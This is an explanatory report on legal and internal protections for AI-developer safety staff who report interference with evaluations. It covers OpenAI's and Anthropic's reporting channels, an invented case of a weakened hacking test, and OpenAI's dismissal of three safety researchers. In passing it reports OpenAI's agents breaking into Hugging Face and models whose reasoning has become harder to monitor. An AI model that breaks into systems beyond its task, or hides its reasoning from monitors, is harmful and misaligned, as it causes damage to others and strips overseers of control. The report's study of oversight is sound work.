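# Protecting safety staff at AI developers who report interference with their work

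## What counts as interference with safety work, and what a complaint can do

Companies that develop advanced AI models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, employ safety staff to find out how dangerous those models are. These staff test a model before release, rate its risks, watch how it behaves in use and investigate when something goes wrong. They work for the company that hopes to sell the model, and a manager may want a lower risk rating, a shorter investigation or an earlier launch. If that manager pressures them, they can object inside the company, resign, or go to someone outside it. Whistleblower law, which forbids employers to punish workers for certain reports, covers some of these cases. A few institutions in other fields go further and let the people who do the checking complain about the pressure itself.

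*AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous* (International Business Times UK, 2026) reports on a November 2026 Axios article that drew on more than two dozen sources. Some employees at the two companies told Axios they feared that their leaders would put profit ahead of safety. An OpenAI spokesperson answered that new safety requirements could slow releases, and an Anthropic spokesperson said the company might hold back "even when it costs us". The employees are anonymous and spoke of what their leaders might do, so the article is evidence that some employees mistrust their leaders, not that anyone gave a particular improper order.

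### What safety staff do

A safety function is work inside a developer to find, measure, limit or report the dangers of its models. Much of this work happens before release. An evaluator gives the model a set of tasks, such as the steps of a computer break-in, and counts how many it completes. The count depends heavily on how many attempts the model gets at each task, which software tools it can use, and whether the evaluator has switched off its refusals. A model that fails on one attempt may succeed within ten, and an attacker can try that many times.

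Other staff turn such scores into a risk rating. Several developers publish frameworks with danger thresholds, levels of ability at which the company promises to add safeguards or hold a model back. OpenAI set up a Preparedness team in December 2023 to track catastrophic risks. Its first framework covered cybersecurity, persuasion, models acting autonomously, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. By 2025, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, the company had spread that work over several teams and made an internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, responsible for governing it.

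Safety work continues once people are using a model, inside or outside the company. Monitoring staff review records of what the model did and follow up behaviour that automated systems flag. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes an OpenAI statement listing resources its researchers use, including checkpoints (saved copies of a model from different stages of training), evaluation data and monitoring systems.

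In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into the software company Hugging Face. Members of OpenAI's safety teams helped investigate, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). OpenAI also let researchers from two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examine internal records of the attack.

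### Interference and ordinary direction

Interference is an order, pressure or obstruction that changes the conduct or result of safety work for reasons other than the work's soundness. Managers may properly set priorities, assign staff and correct errors. Such ordinary direction is not interference, even if safety staff dislike it or the manager is wrong. Canada's military police, who can formally complain of interference, work under a similar distinction. According to the Military Police Complaints Commission's *Special Report on Interference* (2014), a police supervisor who steps into a case in good faith does not interfere, even if mistaken about the law, but one who acts out of self-interest or favouritism may.

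Underfunding a safety team is not necessarily interference with its work. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in 2024, he complained that his team, which worked on the control of future AI systems, was "struggling for compute" (computing power), although the company had promised it 20 per cent of its total. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reported the complaint. On his account, OpenAI broke a promise and perhaps set bad priorities, but a shortage of computing power does not by itself show that anyone tampered with a finding. An order to leave a finished result out of a risk report is interference, even if it leaves the team's budget untouched. A cut is also interference if a manager withdraws computing time from a particular test because the early numbers look bad, since the manager is using the budget to change the result.

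Interference can be hard to tell apart from legitimate correction. Suppose an investigator rates an incident as serious and her manager sends the rating back. He is doing his job if his reason is that she misread the times in a log, but he is interfering if his reason is that a serious incident would delay a launch. Either way, a colleague looking at the file would see the same change from "serious" to "minor". The Military Police Complaints Commission's *Interference Case MPCC‑2001‑061 Summary* gives a similar example of legitimate correction, in which a superior intervenes because a subordinate neglected to interview a witness.

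The last pair concerns publication. Companies normally control what they publish. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI states that it has the final say over the content of its system cards, the documents that describe a model's tests and risks. A manager may cut a passage because it would help an attacker or reveal a trade secret, but cutting it because it makes the model look dangerous is interference. OpenAI has accepted nearly the same distinction in its terms with Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception. Those terms, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, allow OpenAI to ask Apollo to redact confidential information "but not simply because a finding is unfavorable". The clause covers Apollo's reports, not the instructions managers give to OpenAI's own staff.

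In most of these cases, whether an instruction counts as interference depends on the reason for it, which is usually found in conversations and messages that safety staff cannot see. They see only the changed rating or the missing paragraph. A complaint system that required proof of motive at the outset would therefore reject many sound complaints, while one that treated every changed rating as suspect would overwhelm managers with inquiries about routine corrections.

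### An invented example: the rerun test

The following case is invented. A developer has promised in its published framework to add safeguards before releasing any model that completes more than 20 per cent of a set of hacking tasks. Three weeks before the launch of a new model, an evaluator tests it with ten attempts per task and a full set of software tools, and it completes 31 per cent. The product vice-president orders the evaluator's team lead to rerun the test with one attempt per task and no tools, and to report only the lower figure. The model completes 14 per cent on the second run. The risk report includes that figure and omits the first run.

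Four people know part of this:

- The evaluator has both results and knows how the conditions differed. She did not hear the order.
- Her lead heard the order and passed it on.
- An engineer on another team, who looks after the computers on which the tests run, saw that someone had repeated a finished job with fewer attempts and no tools. He is an outside employee: he works for the same developer but does not belong to the team whose safety work the order affected.
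- A contractor, whom another firm pays, wrote some of the tasks and saw the first score.

The rerun alone is little evidence of interference. Evaluators often repeat tests, and a company may have good reason to learn how a model performs without tools. If the vice-president had asked for both figures, each listed with its test conditions, the request would have been ordinary direction. He interfered by having the team weaken the test to get a lower number and then hide the higher one. Of the four, only the lead can testify to that directly, and she has a reason to keep quiet because she carried out the order.

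### Two kinds of legal help

Suppose the evaluator reports the rerun to a public authority and the developer dismisses her. Her report is a protected disclosure if the law forbids her employer to punish her for it. Retaliation is harm done to her because of the report. Dismissal and demotion are the obvious forms, but *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026), a guide for legislators, also lists punitive transfers, harassment, reduced duties, withheld promotions and threats of any of these.

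A complaint can remedy the harm done to her personally. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, a whistleblower can typically sue the employer or complain to a government agency, and often seeks money or her old job. The dispute is then about why the company dismissed her. Under the standard Ganz and Koch recommend, she must first show that her report contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. A court can settle both points without deciding whether the weaker test had any scientific justification. Even if she wins in full, the 14 per cent figure may stay in the risk report and the model may stay on sale.

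Safety staff face a further difficulty because the company pays them to report danger. Lawyers call such reports duty speech, and Ganz and Koch warn that American states do not protect it consistently. An employer can argue that the evaluator who reported 31 per cent was merely doing her job rather than whistleblowing.

An interference complaint, by contrast, is a formal complaint that someone interfered with a protected function. It does not cover complaints about how staff performed that function, such as a claim that the evaluator was careless. Whoever receives the complaint examines who gave the order, why, and how it affected the result. Staff can complain even if nobody has lost a job. In the rerun case, the evaluator could complain on the day the report went out, and a finding in her favour would concern the missing 31 per cent.

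A law can let staff have a complaint of interference examined without protecting them from punishment for making it, and the reverse is also possible. The Government of Canada's *National Defence Act* (2003), as it stood until 31 May 2014, let military police complain of interference, but the section that allowed this did not ban punishing them for it. The *National Defence Act* (2014) added that ban. The Institute for Law & AI treats a formal reporting process, such as a hotline or a designated office, as something legislators must decide on separately, so a statute can protect the person who reports without assigning anyone to look into the report.

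Protection also helps the safety work. The Institute for Law & AI regards whistleblower laws as a way of gathering information, since more employees come forward when they have less to fear, and the authorities learn things they would otherwise have missed. But that benefit depends on a recipient who acts on the information, and Ganz and Koch, who argue at length for stronger protection, consider an agency with power to act equally important. The complaint, in turn, depends on protection. If the evaluator expects to lose her job for using it, she probably won't, and the examiner will have nothing to examine.

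### Four questions for any regime

**Who has standing?** Standing is a person's legal right to bring a complaint. In a law against retaliation, the equivalent question is whom the law protects. Under Canada's *National Defence Act* (2014), only military police who conducted or supervised an investigation can complain of interference with it, although anyone can complain about military police conduct, whether or not it affected them. If the interference rule applied to the rerun test, the evaluator and her lead could complain, but the engineer and the contractor could not. California's SB 53, a 2025 state law on advanced AI, likewise limits its special protection to employees responsible for dealing with critical safety risks.

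Narrow standing would let only two people complain here, and they are the two over whom the vice-president has most power. If both stay silent, no one else can start an inquiry. Narrow standing does have some merit, since the engineer who saw a changed job may have misread it. Some whistleblower laws similarly leave out contractors. The Institute for Law & AI advises against that exclusion for AI because outside testers are well placed to notice new risks.

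**What may a person report?** Many laws protect only reports of lawbreaking. The Institute for Law & AI describes a company that releases a model after its own tests show that the model can, with little effort, help someone make biological weapons. If the release breaks no law, California's general whistleblower statute does not protect an employee who reports it. Laws that also cover serious danger to the public would help in that case, but they are poorly suited to the rerun test, where the evaluator knows that the company's measurement of the danger is false but may have no view on whether the model is dangerous.

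A rule protecting reports of company policy breaches would cover a report of the rerun, since the developer had published its threshold. But the Institute for Law & AI argues in comments on a draft policy report that a law limited to such breaches would discourage companies from adopting strong policies. Making interference itself reportable would cover the rerun without giving companies that reason to avoid strong policies, though the law would have to define interference.

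The Whistleblowing International Network's *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees* distinguishes between reports to the employer, to a government body and to the public. An internal channel is quick and keeps trade secrets inside the company, but the people who run it may answer to the executive whose order is in dispute. Ganz and Koch therefore want it to be independent of executive management and the legal team, preferably under the board of directors. They do not recommend legal protection for public disclosure in the United States, where they find no precedent for it.

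Outside experts who work within a developer could also receive complaints, though at OpenAI they would find it hard to do so in confidence. OpenAI announced agreements with four such groups on 16 November 2026. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months inside the company to find out whether models try to subvert the controls on them. The team has no mandate to judge managers' orders. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replies that the assessors can ask to speak to further employees. If the engineer in the rerun case approached them, the company would still hear of it before he had explained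 what he saw.

**What can the recipient do?** A recipient may only be able to file the report, or it may have the power to demand documents, question witnesses, publish findings, order a correction or impose a fine. To resolve the rerun case, it would need the settings of both runs, the vice-president's messages to the lead, and someone able to judge whether one attempt without tools was a defensible test. Ganz and Koch ask for such technical expertise in any agency that takes AI reports, along with fixed deadlines for investigation, since they think the main reason people don't report is that they expect nothing to happen. Even a recipient with all of this might only reach a finding. Unless it can also order the developer to correct the risk report, the 31 per cent figure will become public only if the developer agrees to publish it or the recipient has the power to do so.

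## Chains of command and internal reporting channels at AI developers

At an AI developer, the executive who approves a risk report may also receive complaints about it. One officer does both jobs at Anthropic. OpenAI separates the two jobs, but its executives make the final decision on a release, and a manager helps decide what action to take after a misconduct inquiry.

### Who can overrule a safety finding

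Under OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, staff test each covered model before release and compile the results in a Capabilities Report. The Safety Advisory Group reads the report and decides whether the model has crossed a danger threshold or whether the group needs more evidence. Staff describe the planned protections in a Safeguards Report, and the group judges whether those protections reduce the risk enough. It can then recommend release, ask for more testing or propose stricter conditions. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision on every recommendation, so it can release a model against the group's advice.

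A spokesperson told Obsolete in 2025 that the group's leaders serve one-year terms, to combine continuity with fresh views. A drawback of rotation is that a chair who rules against a launch may be working a year later for the executives whose launch she delayed.

The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board is above the company's executives. In September 2024 OpenAI gave the committee authority to delay launches over safety concerns, according to Peters in *Openai independent safety board stop model releases*. The committee now belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, the directors of an Irish subsidiary separately oversee the most serious risks for the purposes of European law.

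The attorneys general of California and Delaware added a condition when they let OpenAI restructure as a for-profit company. Not For Private Gain (2026) describes the condition as requiring directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that advanced AI benefits humanity, when they make safety and security decisions. This duty does not apply to a product vice-president who pressures an evaluator.

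Evaluators work further down the chain of command. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI placed its safety department under Mia Glaese, vice-president of research and safety, according to the Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ's *Yapay zeka devinde yeni sarsıntı*. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, argued that the merger would give safety engineers a say much earlier in model development and launch decisions. The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had dissolved its Preparedness team in July, which the company denied (Constantin, *OpenAI preparedness team*, 2026). A spokesperson quoted in ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) said the research leads for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety.

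Whichever account of the team is right, those leads report to Jain, and Jain reports to Glaese, who is responsible for research as well as safety. The team therefore lacks an independent reporting line, which would run to someone not responsible for product or schedule. Glaese's dual role does not necessarily make her lenient. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI said it would rewrite the Preparedness Framework, and Glaese said that staff could not proceed with their training runs until the runs met the new requirements (quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*). But an evaluator who thinks Glaese has made the wrong decision can turn only to more senior executives in that line.

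Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version of 8 July, the company's experts draft a Risk Report every three to six months and colleagues comment on the draft. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or deployment may go ahead. They send the report to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with power to appoint directors, only after making these decisions. The board and the Trust must approve a report only if Anthropic's case for going ahead rests heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk that other developers' models already pose.

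In April 2026, Anthropic gave the Trust the power to request an external review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers, according to the policy's update log (Anthropic, 2026). The Trust still cannot stop an ordinary release under the policy, and safety staff have no independent reporting line to the Trust or the board. However, the two executives must forward internal feedback along with the report, so the directors should receive any objection an evaluator writes into that feedback, provided the executives pass everything on.

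Google owns Google DeepMind, so executives outside the laboratory can have authority over its models. Its staff may well be able to report concerns without going through their managers, but by January 2026 the company had published no whistleblowing policy from which outsiders could learn who ultimately receives such reports.

### The exit agreements and the "Right to Warn" letter

AI developers began to publish their rules on reporting after a dispute over agreements that OpenAI made departing employees sign. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that the agreements barred former employees from ever criticising the company. Those who refused to sign could lose all their vested equity, the shares or similar rights they had already earned, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI insiders warn of 'human extinction' risk from AI systems*. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused and put nearly $2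 million at risk. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, but the law offered him little help, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), which describes his case.

In June 2024 Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They argued that ordinary whistleblower law did not help them because many of the risks they feared were still legal. They asked AI companies to accept four principles:

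- The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by withholding vested pay or shares.
- It will set up a verifiably anonymous process through which current and former employees can take concerns about risk to the board, to regulators and to a suitable independent organisation.
- It will let them raise such concerns openly, including in public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
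- It will not retaliate against employees who make confidential information about risks public after other processes have failed.

OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous "integrity hotline" and a Safety and Security Committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). In a note on its current policy, OpenAI (2026) says the hotline started in April 2024, about two months before that reply.

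In a further complaint in July, whistleblowers wrote to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator of financial markets, that OpenAI's agreements could penalise workers who raised concerns with federal regulators. They also wrote that the agreements made workers give up their right to whistleblower awards. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers* describes the letter, citing a Washington Post report. OpenAI denied ever trying to bar disclosures to regulators. It published its whistleblowing policy a few months later, and Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* questions how much of it was public relations.

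The companies have since met some of these demands. Anthropic has promised in its scaling policy not to impose non-disparagement terms that could discourage staff or former staff from raising safety concerns in public. Any non-disparagement clause it offers must leave them free to raise those concerns and to reveal that the clause exists. OpenAI has widened its anonymous channel and tells staff that they may go to a public authority without informing the company first. Neither company's published commitments fully meet the letter's last request. OpenAI still forbids staff to reveal trade secrets unless the law protects the disclosure. It lists unauthorised leaks to the media as misconduct, and mentions only in an appendix on European law that the law may sometimes protect disclosure to the press.

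### How the channels work now

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024) was three pages long and directed staff to their manager, human resources, the legal department or a hotline called the Integrity Line. The 13-page version of 12 January 2026 opens the channel to employees, interns, agents and anyone else who provides services to the company (OpenAI, 2026). The Compliance team manages the Integrity Line and can exchange messages with people who report anonymously.

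Compliance handles each report according to its classification. "Misconduct" means a breach of law or company policy, including an intentional breach of OpenAI's rules on testing AI safely. The company aims to acknowledge such a report within two business days. After checking for conflicts of interest, it assigns an investigator, who gathers documents and interviews those involved. The investigator discusses the findings with departments such as human resources, then reports to "the appropriate manager for alignment on outcome". The person who complained should get an update within 30 days. In cases such as retaliation, the company may check on them again 30 to 45 days after the case closes.

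OpenAI responds to an "AI Safety Concern", a good-faith worry that its technology could cause harm, with a review that it says is not a formal investigation. Compliance and subject experts ask whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. They may conclude that these people have properly made a business decision, or they may take the matter to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's safety committee.

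The lighter process suits honest disagreements about what a test shows, but it is a poor fit for interference complaints, which concern someone's conduct. OpenAI's documents are also not fully consistent. In the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promised to "track and appropriately investigate" reported breaches of that framework, yet the 2026 policy lists non-compliance with the framework as an AI Safety Concern. It would help a complainant to state at the outset that the breach was intentional, which makes it misconduct.

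Anthropic's published channel has a narrower scope, but the company promises to investigate reports promptly, correct any breach it confirms and keep a record of each report and its findings. Staff can report suspected breaches of the scaling policy, by name or anonymously, to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to at least one executive who does not report to that officer. The board receives a quarterly update that covers even unsubstantiated complaints, so executives cannot dismiss a complaint without the directors learning of it. If the company confirms a breach that involves a material safety risk, it must tell the board promptly.

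Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* list two other channels, an emergency system for harmful uses of its services and a forum for suggesting safety improvements. Neither serves someone who wants to accuse a manager. Anthropic has separate policies for other misconduct, but it had not made them public when AIWI, a nonprofit that advises AI whistleblowers, reviewed the reporting policy.

Anthropic and OpenAI have both had to decide how to handle reports about senior executives. Under the Anthropic policy that AIWI reviewed, reports went to Jared Kaplan, the Responsible Scaling Officer, and reports about Kaplan went to the company's president. Anthropic has since required that at least one recipient of reports about the officer be a board member. Its scaling policy has no matching rule for complaints about the chief executive, who decides on Risk Reports with the officer. OpenAI may notify the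 board's Audit Committee of a serious allegation, but has set out no separate procedure for allegations against senior leaders. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) lists such a procedure among the steps that California law requires and OpenAI's policy omits.

AIWI also found no right of appeal and no direct path to the board's safety committee for a person who disagrees with the outcome. It judged that OpenAI had at least partly met eight of its 13 recommendations, and it called the policy the most comprehensive that any leading developer had published. The assessment covers only the policy's text, and OpenAI may do more or less in practice than it has written down.

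OpenAI's policy names several external bodies, including the Securities and Exchange Commission, Congress and the California attorney general's whistleblower hotline. The governance section of Anthropic's scaling policy names none, but according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025), Anthropic told the institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, that its internal rules protect external reporting.

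Both companies forbid retaliation, but an employee may not be able to sue over a promise in a company policy. AIWI points out that most American technology workers are employed at will, meaning their employer can dismiss them without giving a reason, and that contracts usually preserve that power. OpenAI also excludes "honest feedback or performance management" from its definition of retaliation. The exclusion is reasonable, since reporting a concern should not shield an employee from ordinary criticism, but someone must still decide what the company's motive was when it is disputed. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said it dismissed her for sex discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues observe that almost nobody could prove that this was retaliation.

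### Which policies are public, and whether staff trust them

In July 2025, Whistleblower-Netzwerk (2025), a German organisation that hosts AIWI, announced a campaign to make the leading developers publish their whistleblowing policies. Only OpenAI had already done so. The campaigners asked developers to publish their policies first, and then to provide evidence that the policies work. *Call on AI companies*, the campaigners' post, explains that at this stage they were grading the developers' openness, not the quality of their policies.

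In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), Anthropic and Elon Musk's company xAI each said they had a whistleblowing policy but kept it private, and the Chinese developer Z.ai preferred not to answer. By January 2026 Anthropic had published its policy on breaches of the scaling policy, and in March it posted a revision that added reporting channels and a way to inquire informally about possible breaches. AIWI still listed Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI as having published nothing. People at those companies can presumably read their own policies, but job applicants and outside lawyers cannot compare them with those of other companies.

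On its campaign page, AIWI says it has evidence that many AI employees "don't know, understand, or trust" their companies' policies. It gives no sample size or percentages for that claim, so readers cannot tell how common the mistrust is or whether it is worse at some companies than at others.

Figures from other industries give some reason for caution about internal reporting. The campaigners cite data from the Securities and Exchange Commission's award programme, in which three-quarters of successful whistleblowers had first tried to resolve the matter inside their organisation. AIWI cites research by Kohn and others, who found that internal whistleblowers account for over 90 per cent of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. That share may be so high partly because most whistleblowers report internally first, so it does not prove that going outside is safer, but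 it does show that retaliation often begins before any public authority has heard of the problem. AIWI advises staff with a serious concern to see an independent lawyer before they use the company's channel.

### The rerun test inside OpenAI and Anthropic

If the rerun test had happened at OpenAI, the vice-president's order would have broken the Preparedness Framework. The framework requires tests that approximate a model's full capability, with the strongest settings and the best available supporting software, but the order allowed only a single attempt, without tools.

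All four witnesses could use the Integrity Line. The contractor would normally go to his own employer first, but OpenAI waives that step when the concern involves one of its employees. Staff may also ask for a summary of a model's test results and of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, within limits for sensitive material. If the engineer asked for one and it gave only the 14 per cent result, he would know that the earlier run he had noticed was missing.

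Anonymity would help him more than the others. The line conceals a reporter's identity from the company's systems, but the content of a report can still reveal who wrote it. Only the team lead heard the vice-president give the order, so an account of what he said would identify her. OpenAI protects people who refuse to take part in misconduct, but it does not promise leniency to someone who carried out an improper order and reported it later.

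If Compliance treated the report as misconduct, an investigator could read the vice-president's messages and interview the lead. An executive senior to him would probably then help decide the outcome. If Compliance treated it as an AI Safety Concern, reviewers would ask whether the decision-makers had enough information. That question is useful here because the Safety Advisory Group never saw the 31 per cent figure. The group might then get the figure quickly, without anyone asking why it was missing. Neither process requires OpenAI to tell the public that the first figure existed.

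At Anthropic, the evaluator, her lead and the engineer could all report a breach, because the scaling policy requires a Risk Report to document the relevant tests and their results. They might first have to show that this test counted as relevant, because none of the policy's four danger thresholds covers hacking as such. Two concern different levels of help with chemical and biological weapons, one concerns AI systems that might carry out sabotage, and one concerns automated research. The contractor's position is less certain because the company wrote its reporting policy for employees and board members, although AIWI read it as also covering research partners and outside evaluation organisations.

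The Responsible Scaling Officer would be in an awkward position to judge the complaint. He approved the report that omitted the result, perhaps without knowing of the first run, and confirming the complaint would mean admitting that the report he approved was defective. The rule that brings in a board member applies to complaints about his own conduct, which may not cover a complaint against a vice-president. The evaluator could go to the other executive instead. Anthropic also gives the unredacted report to at least 200 employees, so a colleague who knew about the first run might notice that it was missing.

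### Staff organising in 2026

Employees have also begun to act together outside these channels. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Workers at Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google discussed his posts in office messaging channels, encrypted chats and private dinners, according to a New York Times article reprinted in The Irish Times. Six of the dozen employees interviewed said some staff were urging top executives to pause development until proper safeguards were in place. Safety researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI and an employee of Google DeepMind publicly voiced their fears under their own names.

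That same week Pamela Mishkin, who used to work at OpenAI, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff. It aims to help workers collectively "hold a company to its safety commitments", and Mishkin urged those who stay in their jobs to consider what leverage staying gives them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees in a meeting that the company was willing to slow down alongside its rivals. The timing suggests that staff unease had some effect, though the break-in at Hugging Face and growing political attention also gave the company reasons to consider slowing down.

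After OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026, the podcast host Rob Wiblin argued that such pressure works because companies fear losing the people they need. That may be true of disputes about a company's general direction, on which thousands of employees can form a view. It is less plausible for a single altered test result, which few people know about and none can discuss freely. OpenAI counts leaks to third parties and the use of unapproved communication channels as misconduct, so it could investigate the engineer if he described the rerun in an encrypted chat with friends at other laboratories.

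## OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026

At the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. The company says they mishandled sensitive information. The three researchers say OpenAI punished them for raising safety concerns and for working with outside researchers. OpenAI has not published the evidence it acted on.

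### The months before the dismissals

Korbak, Wang and Balesni all worked on whether people can tell what an AI model is doing. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the open letter they published after their dismissal, describes their jobs. OpenAI's reasoning models write out their working before they answer, and staff can read this "chain of thought" for signs of misbehaviour. Korbak helped find out why the newest models had become harder to monitor in this way. Balesni worked on tests of whether models follow human intentions. Wang helped lead the company's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

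*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal investigation reprinted by Hindustan Times, gives the fullest account. In the summer of 2026, workers at several AI companies were discussing new designs that would let a model reason for longer while writing down fewer of its steps. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, drafted a proposal that companies avoid such designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI chat channel that included Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist. By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal, which he says he discussed with a board member and a senior executive. He also says that OpenAI authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about it, and that he removed company secrets before sending Greenblatt a copy.

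Meanwhile METR was investigating the break-in at Hugging Face, with Korbak as OpenAI's technical contact. METR hired Greenblatt on contract to help read the logs. OpenAI staff disagreed about the scope of the inquiry. According to the company, Mia Glaese, the vice-president of research and safety, wanted to keep outside groups from seeing its intellectual property. Korbak says he objected that METR would get too little access. He and Greenblatt exchanged messages on OpenAI's internal chat system and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

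On 1 September the news site The Information reported that Astra, OpenAI's latest model, used a new technique that made it more powerful but its thinking less visible. Pachocki called the report "confused". Within weeks OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. Its security staff questioned several employees, including Korbak, Balesni and Wang, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. Greenblatt denies being the leaker. On some of the phones, the investigators found that the owner had set chats with Greenblatt to delete automatically. A week later OpenAI summoned the three to simultaneous meetings and dismissed them.

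### The public dispute

The Wall Street Journal first reported the dismissals on 1 October, according to Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*. OpenAI did not name the researchers or the outside organisation, but a spokesperson said the researchers had mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures". The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* dates the dismissals to 1 October, while other reports give only the week.

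The three published their letter on 8 October, addressing it to the board's Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to bring in outside safety assessors, to preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and to let its researchers keep talking openly with outside researchers. They also wanted clear rules on how employees may work with outside safety organisations, a request thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. A research leader had already told OpenAI's staff in a 7 October memo that the company "strongly" agreed with the recommendations.

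OpenAI responded publicly on 9 October with a statement from its research leaders, which Financial Express reproduces in *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They wrote that a thorough investigation had found breaches of clear policies and that the breach of trust went beyond anything in the letter. They declined to say more because the company generally keeps employment matters private.

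Korbak had by then written on X that talking to METR "was my job". He said he believed OpenAI dismissed him because he had warned for months that it was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes the post. Balesni wrote that OpenAI had dismissed the researchers for putting safety before its near-term corporate interests, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

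The table below compares the two sides' positions as KJZZ and the Wall Street Journal reported them. It also includes points from the letter, which Engadget summarises in *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*.

| Point | The researchers | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for dismissal | OpenAI told Korbak it was the way he communicated with METR, Balesni that he spoke too much to outside safety groups, and Wang that she had repeatedly opened an executive's email | The three broke policies on sensitive information more than once |
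| Confidential information | They never gave any to anyone outside the company | They mishandled it, and not only in their work with an outside evaluation group |
| Outside contacts | They coordinated these with board members and senior executives | They went outside company procedures, and OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal |
| The executive's email | Wang had asked OpenAI to remove her access nearly a year earlier. She opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once | The company had no problem with the access itself |
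| Written explanation | They received none | It keeps individual employment matters private |
| Safety concerns | Korbak and Balesni believe these were the real reason | These played no part |

Both sides agree that Korbak was OpenAI's contact for METR, that he used Signal, and that Wang could open the executive's inbox. Korbak defends disappearing messages as basic security practice in Silicon Valley, so he and OpenAI disagree about what the setting meant rather than whether anyone used it. The main disputes are whether confidential information left the company and why OpenAI dismissed the people it accused.

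The two accounts of Korbak's dismissal conflict less than they seem to. Talking to METR was part of his job, which is a good answer to anyone who objects that he did so at all. But he told the Wall Street Journal that OpenAI had complained of "unsanctioned channels", and an employee can break OpenAI's rule against unapproved channels while talking to people he is supposed to talk to. However, the company says the use of Signal was not the only reason for the dismissals, and it has not publicly given the others.

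OpenAI's reason for dismissing Wang is less clear. She says the company told her it was dismissing her for repeatedly opening an executive's email, but it then told the Wall Street Journal that the access was not the problem. It may have objected to what she read or to what she did afterwards. Unless OpenAI explains its objection, she cannot respond to it and outsiders cannot assess it.

Outsiders also cannot check what the deleted messages contained, and OpenAI may be unable to either. The messages cannot help the company prove a leak or help the researchers show that the conversations were harmless.

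### Congress and METR since October

On 29 October, twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas wrote to Sam Altman. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, they asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies. They requested answers by 13 November, but such a letter does not oblige a company to reply. OpenAI does not appear to have published a response. None of the three appears to have brought a legal claim, and California's November suit against OpenAI concerns the containment of the company's agents.

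The lawmakers also cited a New York Times report that two OpenAI employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face break-in, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. If that account is right, the episode comes closer to interference than most of what Korbak, Balesni and Wang have described, because the launch schedule determined how carefully the company watched its tests. OpenAI could answer that deciding how much monitoring a test needs is ordinary priority-setting.

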